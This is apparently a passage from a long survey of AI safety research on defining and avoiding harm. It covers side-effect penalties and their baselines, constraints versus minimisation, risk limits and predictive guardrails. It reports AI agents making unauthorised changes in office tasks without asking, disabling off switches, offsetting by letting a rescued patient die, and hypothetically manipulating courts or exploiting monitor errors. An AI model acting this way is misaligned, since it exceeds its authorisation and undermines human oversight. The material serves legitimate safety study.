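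They tried the penalty on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from clinical trials. A patient was harmed if they would have done better with no drug. Compared with the dose that gave the greatest average improvement, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement. They describe the harm done by pursuing that last 2% as an example of Goodhart's law.

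### Who chooses the default?

When the baseline is the default action, Batman does no harm by keeping his own golf clubs, because keeping them is the default. If Robin had already paid for a set in a shop, the default would be for the clerk to hand it over, so refusing would harm Robin.

The baseline is harder to choose when one harmful act pre-empts another. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. For their baseline, Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice doesn't rob Bob but hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't either, so Bob keeps his property and Alice's robbery counts as harm. But they give two cases with the same causal structure in which intuitions differ. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. Most people would presumably say that Alice harmed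 Bob in the robbery, and some philosophers say that she didn't in the shooting. The formula can give either answer, because its user has to choose whether to hold Eve's conduct fixed.

Beckers and colleagues object that with a default action, harm disappears whenever a doctor does what is expected. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero. (Richens and colleagues would use no treatment as the default in such a case.) Beckers and colleagues instead use a default *utility*, d. An act harms someone if:

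- H1: her utility is below d.
- H2: the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of one that was better for her.

The test for causation changes the act while holding some other facts as they actually were. If Batman has no heart attack and the cannonball still doesn't kill him, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because the baseline d is Robin's utility without them. A waiter who receives no tip is harmed in the United States, where d includes a tip, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

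They apply the definition to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, when its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car, with d = 1. Steering into the fence harms Bob because, holding fixed the fact that the car didn't hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt if it hadn't steered. It isn't *strict* harm, which also requires that the alternative would have turned out no worse, because driving straight on would have been worse for him. Bob replies that, with a warning, he could have avoided both the fence and the other car. If the model includes a warning as an option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The manufacturer could therefore change the verdict by leaving that option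 out of the model.

This definition determines only whether harm occurred, but minimising harm requires measuring how much occurred. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), addresses this measurement. Richens and colleagues add that the definition is too hard to compute for models with many possible actions, such as their own model of drug doses.

### Harms that no single act makes worse

Some harms arise only from many acts together. Suppose 1,000 hospital wards overuse an antibiotic, and a resistant infection spreads if at least 900 do. The infection would still spread if any one ward stopped, so no single ward causes counterfactual harm. If a separate system ran each ward, every system could meet the goal "cause no harm" by this measure even though together they caused an epidemic.

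Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a group of acts can be a cause as long as no smaller part of the group would be enough. Any 101 wards form such a group, because without them only 899 would be left. Each ward is therefore part of a cause, and the group as a whole harms the patients. This result is more sensible, but it doesn't settle how much of the harm to attribute to each system. If a single system ran all 1,000 wards, it would count as doing harm even under the simple counterfactual account.

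### Penalising change instead of harm

Computer scientists have tried to protect people from *side effects* without first defining harm. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because its instructions don't mention the vase. Designers can't list everything the robot should leave alone, so some of them subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

reward − β × d(s; s′)

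Here *s* is the actual state, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, which is 1 if the agent is already there, less if it takes more steps, and 0 if it can't get there. With S as the set of all states, *relative reachability* gives a penalty of

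d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), over every *y* in S

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. Ignoring travel time, an agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the agent would have no reason to spare the other.

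Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of extra goals instead of states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the null action. *Attainable utility preservation* replaces the agent's reward R with

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The extra goals can be random, because an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

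### Three baselines

Both penalties need a baseline, and each of the three main candidates has its own degenerate minimum.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent could no longer reach any state in which the dish exists, so it takes the dish off the belt first. This is *interference*, which means preventing changes that the agent should leave alone. A ward system with this baseline might stop recovered patients from going home.

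Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the real vase stays whole. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*.

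On a hospital ward, offsetting could lead a system to revive a patient and then let her die. Suppose the system earns 10 points for reviving a patient who would otherwise have died, then loses 1 point for each of the next 20 hours in which the ward differs from the baseline, where she is dead. Keeping her alive gives a total of −10, while letting her die an hour after reviving her gives 9. With a penalty of 0.1 points an hour, the totals are 8 and 9.9, so the system still lets her die.

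Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. An agent that rescues a vase is penalized once for the rescue, after which the safe vase is part of the baseline and the agent has no reason to break it. This comparison can miss delayed effects, since a vase dropped from a tall building is still whole one step later. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after each action.

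Even with that remedy, the agent may fail to correct a delayed harm, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, closing the door could even increase the penalty, because saving the vase would change what the agent could do later.

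| Baseline | Customer's sushi | Rescued vase | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away | Keeps it safe | Closes it |
| Agent never acted | Leaves it alone | Puts it back on the belt | Closes it |
| Agent inactive for one step | Leaves it alone | Keeps it safe | Leaves it open |

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is a reasonable standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the baseline includes a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A ward where all care stops would be an equally poor standard.

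### The early experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids of squares. In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility both led to interference when the baseline was the starting state. With the never-acted baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt under most versions of the penalties. An exception was the version of relative reachability that penalised only irreversible losses, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so incurred no penalty. With the one-step baseline, both penalties avoided interference and offsetting.

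Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, which also tested whether the agent would disable its off switch. Their full method passed all five. The version that used the starting state as its baseline failed the tests for interference and the off switch, and the version that used the never-acted baseline failed the test for offsetting. Five random extra goals were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended this work to a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation whose simple rules produce complicated patterns. A single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in that environment.

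In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took a customer's sushi in every episode. It never took the sushi when the reward covered only tasks that would still have been achievable had the agent done nothing from the start. An approximate version, meant for larger environments, reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. It was less reliable at preventing side effects. In one puzzle, the agent still caused about one per episode, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

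### Which effects should an agent undo?

Going back to the never-acted baseline solves the door problem but brings back offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that people sometimes want offsetting. The agent should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the rescued vase intact, since that was the goal of the rescue. None of the baselines they reviewed distinguishes these two cases.

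Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real side effects, and that the reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Some tasks also have no clear point at which they are done.

A more capable agent may make matters worse. Weather is chaotic, so almost any action eventually changes it. An agent that could predict these changes would count everything it did as a large departure from the baseline, and might do nothing. Reducing the penalty would let it act, but the penalty might then be too small to stop it from causing a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty on change needs some notion of which changes are good, bad or neutral. Designers would then need to know what people value, which the penalty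 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Side effects in language-model agents

Recent work has moved from gridworlds to language models that use software on someone's behalf. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty to such agents, comparing each proposed action with a cautious alternative such as deferring or doing nothing.

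*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the counterfactual baseline with a list of permissions. It gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of changes the user had authorised, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counted as "collateral damage". For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem.

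Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The worst results came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs.

Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also involved unauthorised changes. Ambiguous tasks raise this figure, because every run on them counts as achieving the goal, even if the model forwards the wrong email. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

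An authorisation list is much easier to apply than a counterfactual, since a checker only has to compare two sets of changes. In a blinded audit, human annotators reached a clear majority on 78 disputed changes and agreed with the checker on 72 of them. But the list measures permission instead of harm, so it counts a harmless unauthorised comment on a ticket as damage and ignores an authorised email that upsets someone. In a smaller test with three models, requiring confirmation before any change reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

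## Forbidding an act versus minimising how often it happens

An office assistant that must keep the number of unauthorised changes as low as possible might lock a colleague out of his account without permission, to stop him from making three unauthorised changes. An assistant that must never make an unauthorised change is forbidden to do this. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew the same distinction for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone whose goal is to minimise violations may violate one person's rights to prevent several other violations. A *side constraint* forbids violating anyone's rights for any goal, even that of reducing violations.

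*Nozick on Rights* discusses a standard example in which an angry mob will kill several people unless the sheriff frames an innocent man. A sheriff who aims to minimise rights violations will frame him, but a side constraint against violating rights forbids this, even though the mob will then violate more rights than the sheriff would have.

### One killing to prevent five

*The Cost of Constraints* (2021) uses a simpler case. Five people are each about to murder a different victim, and a man called Protagonist can stop all five murders by killing a sixth person. If he does, one person dies instead of five.

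A side constraint against killing forbids a person to kill even to prevent more killings. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) asks how this can be rational. If killing innocent people is so objectionable, why is it wrong to do what leads to the fewest killings? Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*, after the family of moral theories that forbid some acts even when those acts would have better results. Scheffler traces the puzzle to a principle people rely on all the time, that someone who wants a goal achieved should choose the option that achieves it better.

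The main reply is that people are not interchangeable. Essential Scholars' (2022) introduction to Nozick explains that side constraints protect each person's capacity to plan and lead a life, so nobody may use one person as a means to other people's ends. An agent therefore may not use the sixth person to prevent the five murders. A critic can answer that the five victims have lives to lead too. The defender must then hold that the constraint governs how an agent treats each person, and that respect for persons isn't a quantity to increase. This position is consistent, but it comes close to restating the constraint instead of explaining it.

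The philosopher Philippa Foot gave a different reply. She thought that people compare outcomes when they act from benevolence, and that justice rules out some acts before the comparison begins. She concluded that it makes no clear sense to call the outcome with one killing "better". Scheffler answers that the puzzle doesn't depend on ranking outcomes, because anyone can count the killings.

The designer of an AI system can favor the constraint without solving the paradox, because the system would be committing a certain killing to prevent five murders it has only predicted, and it may be wrong. If the prediction has a 10% chance of being right, the killing prevents half a murder on average. The prediction would need more than a 20% chance of being right for the killing to reduce the expected number of deaths.

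Rawling explains in *Deontology* that some deontologists accept only *threshold constraints*, which forbid an act unless enough is at stake. A system with such a rule could break it whenever it overestimated the stakes.

### What a prohibition gains and loses

Suppose a hospital wants to protect its patients from assault. A system that minimises the number of assaults could lock patients in single rooms, ban visitors and discharge anyone frail enough to be an easy victim. A system that follows the rule "do not assault a patient" gains nothing from these measures, because it can comply just as well on a full ward with open doors as on an empty one.

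This advantage depends on the wording. "No patient may suffer an assault" covers what other people do, so a system that must guarantee it has an incentive to bring back the locks. The rule must also apply to each act separately. If the system minimises its own violations over a year, it may commit one today to avoid two tomorrow.

The same narrowness means that a prohibition gives no reason to relieve harm that already exists. A sheriff who respects the side constraint won't kill the innocent man, but the constraint doesn't require him to protect anyone from the mob. A system forbidden to assault patients can ignore one who is calling for help, because the rule doesn't rank the acts it permits.

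### Maximising benefit within a limit on risk

An obvious remedy is to combine a positive goal with a constraint. Since almost every act carries some risk, the constraint has to allow a small one:

maximise E[B | a] subject to P(H | a) ≤ ε

Here E[B | a] is the expected benefit of act *a*, P(H | a) is the probability that it causes harm by whatever baseline the designers have chosen, and ε is the highest probability they will accept. The patient in bed 1 might have these options:

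| Option | Expected pain relief | Chance of causing serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary painkiller | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Nerve block | 7 | 0.0008 |
| Very high opioid dose | 7.5 | 0.02 |

Minimising the chance of harm leaves the patient untreated, and maximising relief gives her the opioid. A cap of ε = 0.001 on the chance of harm rules out the opioid, and maximising relief among the other three options gives her the nerve block. If the designers lower the cap to 0.0005, she gets the ordinary painkiller.

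The limit has to apply to what the decision-maker knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a doctor, Jill, can give a patient one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The rule "never give the drug that kills" doesn't help her, because it forbids only one of B and C and she doesn't know which. A limit on the probability of killing him excludes both, since each has a 50% chance of doing so, and leaves her with A.

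### How small risks add up

A limit on each act doesn't limit the total. If a system performs 1,000 independent acts, each with a 0.001 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. After 5,000 acts it is over 99%.

Designers could set a limit for the whole series and divide it among the acts. To keep the chance of any harm over 1,000 acts to at most 1%, they could allow each act a risk of 0.001%. This works even if the risks aren't independent, because the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But a limit that low would rule out even the ordinary painkiller, so the ward would treat almost nobody.

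Philosophers have used the same arithmetic against moral theories that set a limit on risk. With a limit of 0.001, two acts with a risk of 0.0008 each are permissible individually, but doing both is not, because the combined risk is about 0.0016. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individuals, not collections of people. On this view, it matters who bears the risk. If the ward system's 1,000 acts each affect a different patient, nobody faces a risk above 0.001. If they all affect the patient in bed 1, she faces a risk of 63%, and the system should count the acts together.

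That reasonably answers whether the system wrongs any particular patient, but the hospital should still expect about one serious harm per 1,000 acts.

### Human rights as constraints

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose a version of the combined form in which the constraints are human rights. A positive right entitles its holder to something, such as education, while a negative right protects its holder from interference. They would start with negative rights that most countries already protect, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions.

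The system's owner would choose the positive goal. For example, a household robot's goal might be to keep the house clean, and the constraints would forbid it from eliminating the inhabitants to achieve that.

A phrase like "security of person" is too vague to decide cases, so Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behavior as in accordance with human rights if a particular system of adjudication would judge it to be so. An international convention would list the rights. National courts, perhaps specialised ones, would hear most cases against companies, and an international agency with its own adjudicators could settle disputes between states. Only a small minority of behaviors would reach these bodies. AI systems would learn to predict the rulings from case law, human feedback and training data from private firms, and would drop risky plans before carrying them out.

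Bajgar and Horenovsky want the tolerable risk of a violation to be "extremely low but non-zero", and suggest enforcing this limit with a penalty of Rₘₐₓ / *p* for each violation, where Rₘₐₓ is the most reward the system could ever earn from its main task and *p* is the risk the designers want to rule out. If the system can earn at most 100 points and *p* is 0.001, the penalty is 100,000 points. A plan with a 0.002 chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 200 points, which is more than the system could ever earn. A plan with a 0.0005 chance has an expected penalty of 50 points, so the system will accept it only for a gain of more than 50 points.

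The penalty works only if the main reward has a maximum. Bajgar and Horenovsky consider an owner who wants as many happy descendants as possible. The designers could cap the reward by scoring 100 descendants as 90 and 1,000 as 99. But the owner may prefer a 25% chance of 1,000 descendants to a 50% chance of 100. The capped scores reverse that preference, because the first gamble has an expected score of 24.75 and the second has 45.

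Most human rights can also conflict. Courts weigh free speech against privacy case by case, and only a few rules, such as the ban on torture, are absolute. The system therefore still has to predict how someone will balance competing values, which is a large part of why positive goals are hard to specify. For rights, however, courts already exist to produce a single answer.

The proposal assumes that AI systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions and judging their own uncertainty. It also assumes that countries will agree on a convention and enforce it, and that adjudicators will remain independent of the systems they judge. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because a system whose behavior is acceptable whenever a court would accept it has an incentive to manipulate the court. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard manipulation as one of the main unsolved problems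 with their proposal. They suggest letting later adjudicators, with better tools and more evidence, increase penalties. They also suggest having the system predict a plan's consequences and then deciding at random whether to carry it out, so that people can check the predictions for plans that go ahead and adjudicators can judge the other plans without having been influenced by them.

### Bounding the probability of harm

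Any limit on risk requires an estimate of the risk, and theories that fit the evidence equally well may give very different estimates. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm that doesn't require knowing which theory is true. They rely on a theory that is cautious but still plausible.

Suppose the ward system is considering a new drug, and the evidence so far supports three theories:

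| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| It is risky for older patients | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| It reacts with the patient's other medicine | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 3.7%. With a limit of 5%, the system would give the drug, even though the risk is 30% if the third theory is true.

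The first rule in the paper multiplies the two numbers in each row and uses the theory with the highest product. Here that is the third theory, which puts the risk at 30%, so the system withholds the drug. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the chosen theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

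Their second rule covers observations that depend on one another or come from a changing source. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories. In the drug example, the rule discards the third theory and permits the drug when α is 0.2, but keeps that theory and forbids the drug when α is 0.05.

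The second rule guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true risk never exceeds the estimate, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability. If that initial probability was one in 1,000, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005. The system must then consider theories with almost no support, and some of them will make nearly anything look dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 turns. The game "exploded" if a reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding actions tended to be the most dangerous. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions and most rewards. With a high α, explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as averaging the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when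 it accepted up to a 10% risk per action, because a 10% risk repeated over 25 actions gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The bounds assume that the true theory is among those the system considers, that someone has specified what counts as harm, and that the system can calculate each theory's probability. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

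A cautious guardrail offers a partial answer to tampering with the records of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same observations until the recording first fails, so no earlier evidence can separate them. The guardrail would keep both theories, and it could block the first attempt at tampering if the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering itself as harm.

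In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply the same caution to the meaning of safety rules. They propose Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another system's action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule, and block the action if that probability was too high.

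### Can the predictor itself be trusted?

A guardrail of this kind could fail if the predictor deliberately underestimated harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. Their bound is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. C is the most by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous predictor at most once in a million attempts.

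They argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, which few predictors would make by chance. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it doesn't directly favor dangerous ones. The argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. It also assumes that the available data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers.

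In this version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the logarithm of their ratio is too high. It therefore doesn't have to block a harmless answer just because the risk of harm is high either way. But a limit on the ratio permits larger absolute increases where the risk is already high. Doubling the odds raises a 0.1% risk to about 0.2%, and a 10% risk to about 18%.

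Predictive guardrails for today's language-model agents are still far from meeting these assumptions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in two environments. Relying more heavily on predictions didn't consistently make the agents safer, and it could reduce the number of tasks they completed while greatly increasing the cost of running them. Safety predictions were much worse over longer horizons. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so accurate predictions can't fully explain those gains. Perhaps the extra step made the agents more cautious.

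### The nearest unblocked strategy

One of the main objections to constraints is that a capable optimiser will look for the closest thing to the forbidden plan that the rules still allow. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. When its programmers penalise its plan to give people heroin, it switches to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it starts to design a new one. After they forbid it to administer any drug, it plans to pay people to do so, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Eventually it becomes too capable for them to edit, and finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

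Each penalty removes one plan but leaves the goal that made it attractive, so the system can turn to a similar plan. Arbital expects this when a system searches for whatever best achieves its goal, has a huge range of options, and lacks a complete description of what people value. People behave similarly when a law closes a profitable loophole and they move to the nearest legal alternative. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who forbids the centre square can check all the others and be sure that none is equivalent.

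*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist of programs can cover every member of a non-trivial dangerous set. This is a serious problem for Cheng's claim that enough prohibitions leave only acceptable answers.

A commenter on the Arbital page replied that a system built to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad solutions looks "totally doomed", so sensible designers won't build one. That prediction seems too optimistic, since patching a system after each failure is a normal way to develop software.

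A limit on the probability of harm is harder to evade than a list of forbidden acts, because it applies to both cocaine and heroin even if the list names only one. But the system can still find harmful plans that the estimate misses. Suppose it considers a million plans, 100 of which are dangerous, and the guardrail catches 99 of those. If the remaining dangerous plan also has the highest expected benefit, perhaps because it involves cheating, the system will choose it every time.

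Bajgar and Horenovsky recommend making respect for rights part of what the system optimises, so that it doesn't look for ways around a separate constraint. This would help if the system had learned what the rights are for, but if it had learned only to predict rulings, it would have the same incentive to look for mistaken rulings. They and Arbital favor keeping a system close to approved plans. A whitelist, which forbids everything not on it, is much safer against unfamiliar plans than a blacklist, but it prevents the system from using a good new idea until someone has approved it.

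### Do learned prohibitions stay weak?

Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, makes a different objection in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*. It concerns prohibitions that a system learns during training, rather than ones a separate guardrail enforces. Turner calls a learned value a *shard* and thinks of it as a collection of tendencies that certain situations activate.

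Turner's example is a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later she sees some nearby and turns towards it, and the drink that follows strengthens the habit of turning. Then she learns to cross the room for it. Each new habit gives her more opportunities to drink juice, so the value she places on juice reinforces itself and gradually becomes part of how she plans.

An AI trained with the rule "don't kill" might learn to stop when it is about to kill someone, but stopping doesn't lead to more situations in which it can practise. The prohibition may therefore remain a simple reflex while the AI's other values become more sophisticated. In pursuing those values, the AI might eventually find plans that cause deaths without making the killing obvious enough to trigger the reflex. Turner suggests training an AI to want to protect and help people instead.

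A commenter called tailcalled replied that learning depends on how much the learner's choices affect the outcome, or "policy-caused variance". When juice is across the room, walking to it leads to a reward and staying put doesn't, so there is something to learn. If half of the learner's likely choices lead to juice, the variance of the outcome (1 for juice, 0 for none) is 0.25. An AI that can easily avoid killing anyone gets the same result almost whatever it does, so the variance is close to zero. A positive value can fail for the same reason, since someone who always carries a juice dispenser gets juice whatever she does, and someone lost in a desert never gets any.

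On this account, a prohibition could become sophisticated if it were difficult to follow. Another commenter's example is avoiding mouldy food, which can involve throwing things out, shopping and cooking. A ward system that often had to choose between relieving pain and risking an overdose would get a lot of practice at avoiding overdoses, while a rule against stabbing patients would hardly ever affect what it learned. The important difference may then be whether training exercises a value.

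Turner presents the argument as a guess based on intuition, and neither the post nor the reply reports an experiment. If Turner is right, though, the remedy has a drawback, because a system that aims to protect people has a reason to look for dangers everywhere and interfere, as Williamson's humanoids did. A system that merely won't kill anyone has no such reason.

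## What happens when language models are trained on negative signals

Turner and the commenters argued from examples such as juice and mouldy food, but researchers have also trained language models mostly or entirely on what to avoid. Some of these models improve a great deal, while others lose the ability to write a sentence. The outcome depends largely on how the model already tended to behave and on what else in the training limits how far it moves from that behaviour.

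### Where the probability goes

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate a score *z*, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A language model's output probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one must raise others. The simplest training rule for making an output *b* less likely lowers its score by η × (1 − p(b)) and raises the score of every other output *i* by η × p(i), where η is the step size. The increase is proportional to p(i), so the outputs that were already likely get the largest increases.

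Take the ward system whose nurses struck out every schedule that left someone at 7 or above for more than an hour. Treat each plan as a single output, and suppose that the system was considering three of them. One penalty with a step size of 1 has this effect:

| Plan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send the doctor to the four milder cases (penalised) | 50% | 30% |
| Give the patient in bed 1 a nerve block | 40% | 59% |
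| Move the patient in bed 1 to another ward | 10% | 11% |

The nerve block gains 19 of the 20 percentage points, although the nurses never recommended it. If the system's last two starting probabilities had been swapped, the same penalty would have raised the chance of moving the patient from 40% to 59%, and the nerve block would have gained about one point.

The discussion of Cheng's argument assumed that the permitted answers keep their relative proportions. Under this rule they don't, since the nerve block starts out 4 times as likely as the move and ends up 5.4 times as likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and shows that the most likely output other than the penalised one always gains probability.

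The effect is stronger when the penalised output was already unlikely. Suppose the system gives the bad plan only a 2% chance, the move 60% and the nerve block 38%. The same penalty changes these to 0.5%, 66% and 34%. It takes 1.5 points from the bad plan and 4.5 points from the nerve block, which nobody criticised. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers, and concludes that penalising unlikely answers concentrates probability on the most likely one.

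### Learning maths from mistakes alone

The best evidence for negative signals comes from mathematics. Developers often train models on problems with known answers, and a program gives each attempt +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested these two signals separately by training some models only on their own correct attempts and others only on their own wrong ones, using 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset.

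They then tested the models on new problems and measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how varied the attempts are. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a much harder competition:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
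|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with a tenth of the weight on correct attempts | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on mistakes alone produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy on MATH without any loss of variety. Training on correct attempts also raised accuracy, but the model then failed on some problems it could previously solve given enough attempts. The AIME figures are weaker evidence because the competition has 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems.

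The update rule explains the loss of variety. Rewarding one correct solution raises its score and lowers all the others, including other correct ones. With repeated training, the model settles on a few solutions it happened to find early. Penalizing a mistake instead spreads the effect over the alternatives, and the penalty stops once the model no longer makes that mistake. In this respect, the penalty works somewhat like a cessation goal for each problem.

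That finding can be reconciled with the squeezing effect, which reduces variety, because Zhu and colleagues penalised answers that the model itself had just produced, and a model rarely produces answers to which it assigns a low probability. Their analysis also multiplies every adjustment by the probability of the penalised output. With this multiplication, and the step size doubled to keep the result of the first ward example the same, the nerve block in the second example loses less than 0.2 points instead of 4.5. Negative feedback on a model's own common mistakes can therefore preserve variety, while feedback on rare mistakes or mistakes from other sources may reduce it. Rare mistakes may also be less useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that near misses give a model a much stronger signal than random wrong answers.

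Much of the improvement came from ability the models already had. The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer either directly or after long reasoning. With reasoning on, it solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with reasoning off, and penalties alone raised its score to 94.0%, while rewards alone did not improve it. They concluded that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge instead of teaching it new behavior, so a model with little relevant knowledge would probably gain much less. Their experiments covered only Qwen models.

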